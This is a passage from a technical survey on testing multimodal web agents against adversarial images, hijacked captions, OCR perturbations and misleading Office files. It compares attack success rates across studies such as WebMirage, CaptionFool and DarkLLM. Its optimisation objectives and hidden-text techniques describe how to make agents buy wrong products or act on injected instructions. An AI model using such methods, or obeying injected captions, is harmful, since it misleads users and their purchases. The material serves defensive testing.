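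Hiding the captioner's identity gives limited protection. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTypo*, assumed no access to the agent's models. They placed words in a photo, as faintly as they could, and adjusted the size, colour and position until several other models repeated the words in their captions. The attack succeeded on 45% of VWA-Adv tasks against GPT-4o agents, compared with 23% for an earlier attack that used only perturbations. Its disadvantage compared with pixel noise is that a moderator could find the words in the photo.

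### The link between usefulness and vulnerability

Captions helped the agents complete tasks when there was no attack, but also made them more vulnerable to attacks. Wu and colleagues describe a general trend in which changes that raise the success rate without an attack also raise the attacker's. The same happened when the core models wrote their own captions. GPT-4V completed 77% of the user's tasks that way, up from 60% without captions, but the ASR of a transfer attack built on CLIP rose from 21% to 43%.

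A plausible reason is that a core model that relies more on captions gains more from true ones and loses more to false ones. This fits the table, where GPT-4V gained the most from captions (22 percentage points) and was the easiest to hijack, while GPT-4o gained one point and was the hardest. But four models are too few to establish a rule. The 22 points may also overstate the general benefit of captions, because VWA-Adv kept only tasks that GPT-4V could complete with captions, which favours tasks where captions happened to help it.

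Captions added almost nothing to GPT-4o's success on the user's tasks, but a false caption still misled it about half the time. Before attacking a captioner, a tester should run the user's ordinary tasks with and without it. If the success rates are about the same, the developer can remove the captioner and prevent attacks through it with almost no loss in task success.

### One perturbation for many photos

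The attack described so far needs a new search for each photo. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, looked for a single perturbation that would produce the chosen caption on any photo. The target was BLIP, the predecessor of the BLIP-2 captioner in VisualWebArena. In the notation used above, and leaving out an extra term that steers the model's attention, the objective is roughly

maximise Σₓ log p(z | x + M ⊙ δ)

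The sum runs over a small set of sample photos, with the same δ and M for each. The mask M is 1 where the attacker may change the photo and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying value by value. BLIP divides an image into 577 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the mask selects the few patches that most often receive the most attention across the sample photos.

Parekh used 20 photos from Flickr to build the perturbation for each target word, then tested it on 50 unseen photos from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The target took the form "a picture of a …", completed with an ordinary word, an insult or a slang term. Average success for these three groups was:

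| Patches changed | Share of image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 46–61% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 78–89% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 94–96% |

With three patches, the result depended heavily on the word. "Bottle" worked on 80% of the test photos and "wires" on 10%. With seven patches, even "eschew", an unlikely word for a photo caption, reached 94%. The slang terms averaged 95%. Parekh chose them because they tend to get past keyword filters, so a list of banned words would be a weak check on a captioner's output.

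These rates are for an easier task than the one on VWA-Adv, where the rate was a similar 92%. In Parekh's examples, an attack succeeds when the caption contains the target word, such as a caption describing a person on a motorcycle with a bottle. Wu and colleagues' attacker needed captions that would advance a specific goal, some of them several sentences long. The limits on changes to the image also differ. CaptionFool restricts the number of patches it changes but allows strong changes within them, which can leave visible squares of noise. A variant that spreads the change more naturally had to alter about 25% to 35% of the pixels to do comparably well.

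A test on BLIP alone can show that one real captioner has a reusable perturbation, and that finding it takes few photos and no access to the training data. An attacker who has a suitable perturbation can then apply it to each further listing with almost no extra work. People who couldn't run the search themselves could copy the perturbation, though a site that had identified it once could also look for it in other listings. The experiment included no core model, so it can't show how an agent would react. Parekh had full access to BLIP's parameters and leaves open whether the method would work on BLIP-2 or newer models.

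### What to measure again on a newer agent

All the agent results above come from core models released by May 2024. Newer models may follow hijacked captions more or less often than GPT-4o did. Huang and colleagues found encouragingly low rates for recent models on page-based attacks, but those attacks were meant to make the agent click the attacker's buttons and links, not to misinform it about a product. When Han and colleagues retested the caption attack with a different core model, the attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of tasks.

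The captioner's own figure may also be out of date. *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) reports a projected gradient attack on two open-weight models of similar size, with almost the same pixel limit as Wu and colleagues used. The ASR was 53.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.7% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both figures count every run that did not end in the correct purchase, and the models failed in about 10% and 2% of runs even on clean pages, but the gap remains large after allowing for that. The test used both as core models, though LLaVA-1.5-7B is also one of the captioners that Koh and colleagues considered for VisualWebArena. A developer who replaces an old captioner with a newer one might therefore gain some resistance, and can check with little effort by running only the captioner half of the test.

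If the developer changes only the core model, the earlier figure for the captioner still holds. The tester can then write false captions directly into the alt text and measure how often the new model acts on them. This test needs no perturbed photos, and it prevents a failed attack on the captioner from being mistaken for a core model that resists false captions.

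## Comparing attacks on the captioner with attacks on the core model

A product photo can reach the core model twice, as a caption and as part of the screenshot. The results of two studies seem to conflict on which route works better for an attacker. Wu and colleagues found that an attack through the captioner worked three times as often as one through the screenshot alone, while Han and colleagues found that an attack on the core model worked about ten times as often as one on the captioner. The attackers in the two studies had different access, which explains much, but not all, of the conflict.

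### The CLIP transfer attack

An attacker without access to the parameters of any model in the agent can still optimise a photo against CLIP. This public model turns a picture or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A picture and an accurate description of it get similar embeddings. This similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

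Wu and colleagues move the photo's embedding towards a text that describes what the attacker wants the agent to see, and away from a text that describes what is really there:

maximise Σₖ [cos(Eₖ(x + δ), Tₖ(z)) − cos(Eₖ(x + δ), Tₖ(z⁻))], subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

As before, x is the original photo, δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit of 16/256. Eₖ and Tₖ are the image and text encoders of the k-th CLIP model, z is the target text and z⁻ is the negative text. For the blue blanket, z might be "a red blanket" and z⁻ "blue". Suppose one encoder gives the original photo a similarity of 0.20 to the target text and 0.28 to the negative text, for a score of −0.08. If the perturbation changes the similarities to 0.30 and 0.15, the score rises to 0.15. The attacker adds up the scores from four versions of CLIP because noise that fools one encoder may exploit a quirk that no other model shares.

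Wu and colleagues showed the perturbed images to GPT-4V and counted how often its caption matched the target text. The full attack succeeded for 71% of images, compared with 46% without the negative text and between 9% and 31% with only one of the four encoders.

The attack also worked better when the researchers optimised the photo at a low resolution of 180 pixels. They attribute this to larger images having more values to adjust, which makes it easier to find noise that works only on the CLIP models. The resolution at which GPT-4V later received the image made little difference, so resizing uploads alone may not stop the attack.

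The CLIP attack gives the attacker less control over wording than the captioner attack does. It alters a photo so that CLIP treats its meaning as similar to the target's, but it doesn't make any model write a particular sentence. Nearly all the target texts that Wu and colleagues list for this attack are short descriptions, such as one of a phone in a different colour, whereas many of their texts for the captioner attack are instructions. The CLIP attack is therefore more useful to a seller who wants to misrepresent a blanket than to one who wants to give the agent orders.

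### Four ways to reach GPT-4o

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents with both attacks and with text injection:

| What the attacker changes | How it reaches GPT-4o | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | Directly, as page text | 40% |
| One photo | Through a white-box captioner | 31% |
| One photo | Through captions GPT-4o writes itself, and the screenshot | 19% |
| One photo | Through the screenshot only | 10% |

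When the captioner is public, an attacker who can change only a photo has almost as much influence as one who can write on the page. Injected text succeeded in 40% of cases, even though all the user's tasks required looking at an image.

When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them carried the attacker's false description, and the ASR was half that. The white-box captioner produced far more hijacked captions, but GPT-4o acted on only about a third of them. The content of the captions may explain the difference. GPT-4o seldom followed instructions in captions, while the first version of the paper reports an ASR of 48% for false facts. If the captioner's hijack rate was 92% for both instructions and false descriptions, GPT-4o acted on about half of the false descriptions (0.48 / 0.92), much the same as with its own captions.

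The last two rows of the table come closest to a controlled comparison of captioner and core model. In both cases, GPT-4o processes all the images and the attacker has no access to its parameters. The only difference is that the self-captioning agent also uses GPT-4o to caption each photo separately. The ASR was 10% without this step and 19% with it. If both figures come from all 200 tasks, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 16 percentage points, so captioning probably made the attack easier, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

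### Image size and surrounding text

Wu and colleagues built an artificial page to find out why the attack was so much less effective in a screenshot. The page showed a perturbed image followed by three unaltered pictures of other items, all on a blank background. The researchers asked the model to select the first image that matched the attacker's description, and varied the image size, the screenshot size and whether the page also contained text about the original picture.

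| Image size / screenshot size (pixels) | ASR without other text | ASR with other text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Without other text, the ASR rose steadily with the share of the screenshot that the image took up. Accurate text lowered the ASR in every case, by between 7 and 23 percentage points. With text present, the image's size seems to have mattered more than its share of the screenshot, since both 256-pixel images had a higher ASR than both 128-pixel ones, but four pairs of numbers are too few to establish this.

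Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be more exposed, because photos fill more of a phone's screen. The 10% figure may also understate what a seller could do with the screenshot alone, because the text around a photo affects the attack. In VWA-Adv, an attacker with image access can't edit that text, but a real seller usually writes the listing's title and can leave out the word "blue".

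A captioner removes both obstacles for the attacker, because it receives the photo by itself, at a useful size and without the title.

### WebMirage: optimising for the click

Han and colleagues published their attack, WebMirage, in October 2026. Their attacker has the parameters of the core model, which Wu and colleagues' attacker never had. During preparation, the attacker also has the agent's code and knows roughly how the site lays out its pages. During the test, the attacker controls one fixed image and doesn't know the user's exact request, which products will appear next to the image, or what number the agent will assign to it.

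That number is a serious obstacle, because the core model's command has to include it. If the seller's blanket moves down the page and changes from element 3 to element 7, a perturbation that produces "click 3" now helps a competitor. WebMirage deals with this by building many versions of the page during optimisation. In each one, the photo takes a different position among similar items, the items around it change, and the attacker works out the correct label again. Leaving out some details, the objective is

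maximise E[log p(aₛ | pageₛ(x + δ))], subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where s is a randomly chosen version of the page and aₛ is the command that clicks the attacker's item in that version. The captioner attack has the same form, with a caption in place of the command.

Each agent's program discards the core model's reasoning, so Han and colleagues analysed the code to find which words of the reply reach the browser, and optimised the attack to produce only those words. For one VisualWebArena agent, this cut the target from 125 tokens to 8 and raised the attack success rate from 70.8% to 96.2%.

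WebMirage and three earlier attacks were tested on two VisualWebArena agents. Both agents used CogVLM, an open-weight model, as the core model and received BLIP-2 captions as alt text. One agent read the accessibility tree with the screenshot, and the other read a screenshot with numbered marks on its elements. An attack succeeded if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

| Attack | Agent with accessibility tree | Agent with numbered marks |
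|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the listing's text (EIA) | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Photo that steers the BLIP-2 caption (VWA-Adv) | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Photo that makes the core model write one fixed command (Chameleon) | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| Photo that makes the core model click the right label (WebMirage) | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The agents chose WebMirage's image in fewer than 3% of cases where it was visible but irrelevant to the request, so the perturbation didn't make them click it regardless of what the user wanted.

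Han and colleagues also tested new page layouts, using SeeAct on public websites with five other core models. WebMirage lost 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points when the layout changed, while the adapted VWA-Adv attack fell from 8.0–19.7% to 0–5.5%. SeeAct has no captioner, so Han and colleagues aimed the adapted attack at the core model's written reasoning and optimised it on a single screenshot. Its drop is therefore not evidence that captioner attacks fail when a page is rearranged. A separate captioner receives only the photo, so moving the photo elsewhere on the page shouldn't change its caption unless the site also serves it at a different size or quality.

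### Why the two studies disagree

White-box access to the core model can explain why WebMirage did so well, but not why steering the caption worked in only about 9% of cases for Han and colleagues. The captioner attack had succeeded in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o and 67% with GPT-4V. In both studies, the attacker had BLIP-2's parameters and the pixel limits were almost identical.

Writing an instruction directly into the listing also failed more than 90% of the time against CogVLM. Wu and colleagues' captioner attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 40% for their text injection, and Han and colleagues' succeeded 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.6%. (With numbered marks, the caption did better than the text.) In both studies, then, a hijacked caption worked about as well as text on the page, but the studies differed in how readily the core model acted on either.

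CogVLM is an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, and may have failed to act on a long instruction buried in a page. That would fit the trend Wu and colleagues describe, in which agents that are better at the user's tasks are often also easier to hijack. The low rate would then reflect a lack of ability, so a developer could not rely on it as a defence.

An attack's success also depends on the type of goal. Han and colleagues reused one of Wu and colleagues' caption templates and changed only the product name. The template contains an instruction to choose the item whatever else the user asked for. Instructions in captions had succeeded against GPT-4o in only 11% of tasks, while false descriptions of the product had succeeded much more often. Han and colleagues didn't try a false description on the captioner, so their 9% result is a poor guide to the risk from a seller who wants a blue blanket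 described as red.

Differences in scoring probably worked in the other direction. Han and colleagues needed only one click on the right item, which should be easier to obtain than the specific final states that many of Wu and colleagues' goals required, such as a product in the cart. But some of Wu and colleagues' false-fact goals required only a wrong answer to the user, not a click. Nobody has scored both attacks both ways, so the net effect is unknown.

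Han and colleagues adapted the earlier attacks themselves, and researchers generally have more reason to tune their own method than the ones it competes with. They did use the same pixel limit for every image attack and published the prompts, but they don't report how often BLIP-2 wrote the intended caption. If it did so 90% of the time, the hijacked captions had little effect on CogVLM, and the result is evidence about core models. If it did so 10% of the time, the attack mostly failed to hijack the captioner, and the result is little evidence about either component. The similar rate for injected text makes the first reading more likely, though Han and colleagues also had to adapt that attack, which was originally designed to make agents type private information into a form.

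### Does access decide which target is easier?

The two studies may have reached different results because a component is easier to attack when the attacker knows its parameters, and this matters more than the type of component. Wu and colleagues' attacker knew the captioner's parameters but not GPT-4o's, and did better through the captioner. Han and colleagues' attacker knew both components' parameters and did better against the core model.

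If this is right, an attack on a core model should be much less effective when the attacker has to optimise it on other models. Han and colleagues tested this by optimising a photo on one core model and showing it to another. Between unrelated models, the ASR was only 4.5% to 23.8%. The attacker's command became more likely every time, but rarely by enough to change what the agent clicked.

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, built 200 shopping scenarios, each with an expensive item and a cheap one. They perturbed the photo of the expensive item so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item would choose the expensive one, even though the price stayed legible on the screen. The attack succeeded in 82% and 79% of scenarios against two phone agents with open-weight core models, compared with 4% when the photo was unaltered. When they transferred the attack to GPT-4o, Gemini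 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded in 41%, 39% and 35% of scenarios. With one source model instead of two, the rates fell to 13%, 11% and 9%.

These transfer rates are well above the 10% that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o with a screenshot, even though Qian and Kang used only half the pixel limit. In their simpler test, the model had to choose once between two items, and the attacker knew where on the screen the target would appear. They describe this attacker as stronger than a merchant who only uploads a photo.

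The results can be arranged by target and access:

| Target | Attacker knows its parameters | Attacker doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | 31% with GPT-4o as core model (Wu and colleagues); about 9% with CogVLM (Han and colleagues) | 19% with GPT-4o captioning for itself (Wu and colleagues) |
| Core model | about 96% (Han and colleagues); about 80% (Qian and Kang) | 10% (Wu and colleagues); 4.5–23.8% (Han and colleagues); 35–41% (Qian and Kang) |

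Knowing the core model's parameters makes a very large difference to attacks on it in both studies that tested this. Access isn't the only factor, though, because the captioner and the core model weren't equally easy to attack even when the attacker had equal access to both. The attacker did far better against the core model when they had both sets of parameters, and somewhat better through the captions when they had neither.

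The position of each component can explain both results. An attacker who can directly optimise the core model's output can choose the click without relying on another model to act on a caption. An attacker who must rely on transfer needs the photo to strongly affect a model it was not optimised against, which is easier when that model processes the photo alone than when the photo is a small part of a crowded page.

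Image size affects both kinds of attack, but a small image is less of a problem for an attacker with white-box access. In Han and colleagues' tests, WebMirage succeeded in 62.8% of cases when the target image filled only 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% when it filled 5%, and 97.4% when it filled 10%.

Knowing the parameters doesn't guarantee success. Chameleon had the same access to CogVLM as WebMirage but succeeded less than 20% of the time, because it targeted a fixed command while the labels kept changing. Chameleon was also adapted for use as a baseline, so it may be capable of a higher rate. Paredes La Torre's simpler white-box attack worked in only 7.7% of runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the core model. WebMirage reached 92.5% on the older Qwen2-VL, but it is unclear whether the newer model or the simpler attack explains the gap.

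Keeping parameters secret does not always help either. WebMirage images optimised on one model worked on closely related models, such as a newer version or a fine-tuned variant, in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private should therefore assume that an attacker can do nearly as well as if the parameters were public.

Which component a developer should test first depends on the models in the agent. If the core model is closed and unrelated to any public model, and the captioner is public, the captioner is more likely to be the weak point. Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement. If the core model is open-weight or derived from an open-weight model, the developer should attack it directly, and removing the captioner won't solve the problem.

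Success rates also don't measure how much work an attack takes. The captioner attack requires only the photo and the captioner, and the resulting image should produce the same caption in any agent that uses that captioner. WebMirage requires the agent's code, the core model, pictures of competing products and a set of plausible user requests. An attacker who doesn't know which agents will visit the page might reasonably choose the captioner attack, even with a lower success rate per visit.

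All these comparisons combine results from different agents and tasks. A direct test would use one agent with a capable open-weight core model and an open-weight captioner, and attack each component on the same tasks, both with access to its parameters and by transfer from other models. It would need to use both false descriptions and instructions.

### Transfer attacks on newer models

The CLIP results for GPT-4o date from 2024, and both the attacks and the models have changed since. The newer results matter most for agents that use a commercial model to write captions, because they measure how often such a model describes a perturbed image the way the attacker wants.

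In *DarkLLM* (May 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to help turn a written request into a perturbation. The attacker writes what the image should appear to show, the language model converts the request into a list of numbers, and a second network converts those numbers into noise. The same noise works on any photo, so a seller with a hundred listings wouldn't need to search for a new perturbation for each one. Sun and colleagues trained the system against two CLIP models, tested it on commercial models it had never had access to, and compared it with M-Attack, which runs a separate search for each photo.

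| Model that describes the image | DarkLLM | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.6% | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.6% | 69% |

These figures look much worse for defenders than the 38% of GPT-4o's own captions that Wu and colleagues hijacked, but they use a looser definition of success. The tested model described both the perturbed image and a picture of the attacker's target, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success, although the rating instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to related texts that share a general theme but differ in their descriptions.

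Most of the successes were probably of this weak kind. DarkLLM's average score on GPT-5-mini was 0.24 over all images. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes would average only about 0.41 (0.24 / 0.586). For Gemini-3-Flash, the same calculation gives 0.38. A description of "a patterned cloth on a bed" might well count as similar to "a red blanket on a bed", but it wouldn't get the seller's product counted among the red ones.

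*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) includes results with a threshold of 0.8. (MLLMs are language models that also accept images and other media.) At that threshold, AnyAttack, an earlier attack that Sun and colleagues used for comparison, succeeded on at most 0.1% of images against models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7, whereas Sun and colleagues measured up to 60% on GPT-4o. The stricter threshold is only part of the reason for the gap, since the average similarity was also lower, at 0.04 compared with 0.22 for the strongest version Sun and colleagues tried. Comparing rates from two such papers therefore requires checking the threshold and the version of the attack.

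Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, argue that earlier methods rely too heavily on a single embedding for the whole image. Their attack also matches smaller regions of the photo to regions of a target picture, and varies brightness and colour balance during optimisation so that the noise depends less on one encoder. In their tests on open and closed models, it outperformed earlier transfer attacks, and their examples include perturbed photos that led commercial models to describe something close to the target picture. Transfer to closed models therefore remains possible, at least when the model describes a single image.

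None of these experiments involved an agent. DarkLLM's targeted test used 100 separate images, with no web page, user request or competing products. It suggests that a recent commercial model can still be vulnerable when used as a captioner, but it didn't measure how often a wrong caption would lead an agent to buy the wrong product.

### How recent core models handle hostile pages

Evidence about the second step, from what the model reads to what it does, comes from Huang and colleagues' ANGLER. Its agents use the same basic framework as VisualWebArena and read the accessibility tree together with a screenshot. Its four page-based attacks put instructions in ordinary page content, pop-ups, warning banners and advertisements. Their ASR was:

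| Core model | Range over the four page-based attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3–42.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 29.6–38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3–24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0–2.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0–0.5% |

The GPT-4o figures are close to the 40% that Wu and colleagues found for injected text, although the websites and goals were different. This similarity makes it less likely that an easier test explains the newest models' low rates. But being new isn't enough to make a model resistant, since GLM-5V-Turbo is also from 2026 and was about as easy to hijack as GPT-4o.

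A captioner's output goes into the accessibility tree, where these agents also read much of the hostile text. A model that ignores an instruction in a forum post will probably ignore the same instruction in a caption. A seller who uses a perturbed photo to issue commands is therefore unlikely to succeed against GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, even if the captioner repeats the commands reliably.

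That inference doesn't extend to false descriptions, because they contain no instruction for a model to ignore. ANGLER's agents had no captioner and its attacks changed no pixels in product photos, so its results don't measure how often a false caption would make these models buy the wrong blanket.

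## Testing OCR and document text extraction

Like a caption, text extracted from an image or a file reaches the core model as ordinary input. Extraction can fail in three ways. The first is hidden text, which the extractor picks up but a person doesn't see. The seller of the blue blanket could print pale yellow words on the white border of the product photo, where shoppers would overlook them but an OCR tool would copy them out for the agent. The second is an altered transcription. The seller could perturb a photo of the care label so that the tool reads "10% wool" as "100% wool". The third is a mismatch between a file and its display. A spreadsheet may show a total of $1,000 while the extractor returns 1,000,000, the number stored in the cell.

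Only the wool label involves a recognition error. The pale words are in the photo and the larger number is in the file, so a developer who tests only the extractor's accuracy will miss hidden text and file mismatches. Finding those requires comparing the extracted text with what a person sees on the page.

### Faint text in screenshots

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published in October 2025 by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin put instructions on a page in faint light blue text on a yellow background. The assistant extracted the text from the screenshot and treated it as commands, which it could carry out with the browser's tools.

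Chaikin and Sahib write that Comet may have used OCR, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet isn't open source. The core model may instead have read the faint text itself. A developer can inspect the output of a separate OCR tool before the core model receives it, but there is no such output to inspect if the core model reads the screenshot directly.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. The same post describes Fellou, another AI browser, which followed visible instructions on a page as soon as the user asked it to open the page. An assistant may follow visible text as readily as hidden text, though hiding the text keeps the user from noticing the attack.

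### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many systems shrink large images before a model processes them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how this step can reveal hidden text. A program that reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height turns every 16 pixels into one, and some of the 16 may affect the result much more than others. An attacker who alters the most influential pixels can make words appear in the smaller image. At full size, the same pixels may look like slight variations in a dark area.

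The researchers used such an image against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The attack depended on a configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user. It also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and several other products. In Vertex AI Studio, the user saw the full-size image while the model received the small one, so checking the image on screen wouldn't have revealed the attack. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the version the model receives.

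These were also demonstrations without success rates. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured a related effect with 300 generated pictures of textured scenes, such as woven fabric and dense leaves. Each picture contained a hidden instruction. An attack succeeded if a model failed to report the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the picture had shrunk. The average for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash depended heavily on the smaller size:

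| Size after shrinking (pixels) | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The researchers chose 64 by 64 as a stress test and don't suggest that every product shrinks images that far. Their prompt also asked the models what text they could see, which a shopper's request normally wouldn't. When the researchers placed the pictures in web pages, agents noticed the hidden instructions more often than before, but acted on them only about 4% of the time. A developer who tested the image reader alone could therefore greatly overestimate the danger to the agent.

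Testing with fixed images can also underestimate the danger. *Chameleon* (2025), a paper on image scaling that shares its name with one of the attacks compared with WebMirage, reports a success rate of 84.5% for an attacker who adjusts the image after each reply, compared with an average of 32.1% for fixed attacks. A tester should use the product's real resizing step and let the attacker adapt the image to it.

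### Perturbing printed text

The early attacks on OCR assumed white-box access. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, an open-source OCR program whose parameters anyone can download. They took 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings but similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", and perturbed an image of one word until Tesseract read the other. This worked for at least 90% of the pairs in 14 of 16 fonts. They also perturbed images of whole documents. In one email, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21, although the image still showed Tuesday, May 19.

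The transcription errors also caused mistakes in programs that used the text. Song and Shmatikov selected film reviews whose sentiment they could reverse by replacing some of the words, then perturbed images of the reviews so that Tesseract would make those replacements. The transcription didn't have to make sense, because no person was expected to read it. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on one set of reviews, and it fell to zero on another.

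Noise stands out on a clean white page, so Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, confined it to the shape of a watermark. They optimised images of 158 Chinese sentences against one OCR model, with the aim of changing a single character in each. They then gave the same images to Tesseract, as a transfer attack:

| Attack | OCR model that reads the image | Attacker's chosen text | Any wrong text |
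|---|---|---|---|
| Noise anywhere | Model used for optimisation | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Noise in watermark | Model used for optimisation | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| Noise anywhere | Tesseract | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Noise in watermark | Tesseract | 19.0% | 88.0% |

Nearly all the errors were the intended ones on the model that the attacker knew. The attack also caused many errors on Tesseract, but few were the ones intended. Some of these errors didn't require optimisation, since an ordinary watermark made Tesseract misread 17.1% of the sentences.

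Both columns are also needed to judge a defence. When Chen and Xu applied one kind of blur to the watermarked images, the attacker's chosen text appeared only 1.3% of the time, but 98.7% of the transcriptions were wrong. A developer who recorded only the first figure would have wrongly concluded that the blur had made the OCR system secure.

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports that flipping one pixel made Tesseract read a different English word in about half of 100 images of four-letter words. Any other dictionary word counted as a success, so the result gives little indication of how often an attacker could produce a particular word.

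### Why choosing the text is harder than corrupting it

Newer OCR systems often use one model to transcribe a whole page. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026), a pilot study, tested DeepSeek-OCR, an open-weight model of this kind. The attacker, who had only black-box access, made two versions of the page, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, then adjusted the page towards the version that gave the more useful text. The attacker could make at most 181 queries per page.

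The study measures the similarity of two transcriptions, a and b, as

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where M is the total length of the matching passages and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts. Identical texts score 1. An attempt to corrupt a page succeeded only if the similarity to the original transcription fell to 0.05 or less, and none of the nine pages in the pilot met that threshold.

Attempts to make the model output a chosen text also failed. The attacks on the pilot's Chinese pages did not change the transcription. On a separate demonstration page, the requested phrase never appeared, although the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151. On another, the model got stuck repeating the same passage, and the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. Even that output, with a similarity of 0.057, narrowly missed counting as a success.

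The similarity threshold is a poor measure of harm. If an attacker changes one digit in a 4,000-character invoice, the similarity is still 0.99975 (2 × 3,999 / 8,000), although the agent might pay the wrong amount. The pilot is also too small to show that DeepSeek-OCR resists corruption. If the attack's true success rate were 28%, a test on nine pages would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Because anyone can download the model, a real attacker could also have white-box access, which the pilot didn't test.

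Still, the failure to obtain a chosen text fits the earlier results. The OCR model in Chen and Xu's experiment could output 5,989 different characters, so each printed character has 5,988 possible misreadings, and an attacker who wants a chosen text needs a specific one. The rest of the page must also stay the same. Modern OCR models use neighbouring letters as context, so a change that works in one word may fail in another. Song and Shmatikov point out that noise turning "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally".

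An attacker with black-box access also gets little guidance, because the transcription looks the same until the digit changes. With white-box access, they can calculate whether a small change to the image has made the chosen digit more likely, even while the model still outputs the correct one. An attacker who only wants to corrupt the transcription gets more feedback, because any new error shows progress.

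Captioners are easier to steer partly because the attacker can replace the entire caption, with no surrounding text to preserve.

### Page layout and context

A document parser may contain several models. MinerU2.5 first divides a page into regions, such as paragraphs and tables, and decides how to process each one. It then reads the contents. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, optimised the pixels inside a repeated watermark to disrupt the first stage. On a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1, the average text error across 1,651 pages was 0.77 higher than with an ordinary watermark.

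They then swapped clean and attacked results between the two stages. With the layout decisions from the clean page, the parser recovered most of the text from the attacked page. With the layout decisions from the attacked page, it made severe errors even when the content was clean. The damage to this parser came mainly from misjudging the layout, so a developer who tested only character recognition would miss it. An agent's component graph should show such a parser as two components.

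Context can also protect a transcription. *AIRRI* (2026) tested perturbations on three OCR engines. The strongest attack, using changes about four times as large as Wu and colleagues allowed, pushed the word error rate in the targeted regions above 70% for all three. Small perturbations made one engine, GOT-OCR, misread almost a fifth of the characters in isolated lines, but its error rate on full pages stayed near zero. The paper attributes this to GOT-OCR using the rest of the page to compensate for local noise. A tester should therefore give the extractor whole pages if that is what it will receive in use.

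A model that relies on context may also replace unusual text with what it expects. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests for this without an attacker. The researchers changed about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents, rendered them as page images, and checked whether models copied the altered text or silently rewrote it. Running such a test first would keep a developer from blaming an attacker for errors the model makes anyway.

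### Office files that display one thing and store another

An agent given a Word document or a spreadsheet often extracts text from the file's underlying markup instead of using OCR. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that this costs roughly a hundredth as much as turning the pages into images for a model to read. But extractors skip many of the rules that Office programs apply when they display a file.

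In this study from November, Li built five attacks that exploit the difference. None of the files contained an instruction to the model.

| Attack | What a person sees | What the extractor returns | Success across eight systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | A report that mentions no security certification | The report with a false claim of certification | 65% |
| Missing text | A manual with a pressure limit of 80 psi in the footer | The manual without the limit | 58% |
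| Number format | A total of $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Slide order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

The slide attack works because the file gives the position of each text box but no reading order. Moving a box by less than a pixel, or listing the boxes in a different order in the file, can change the order of the extracted text without visibly changing the slide.

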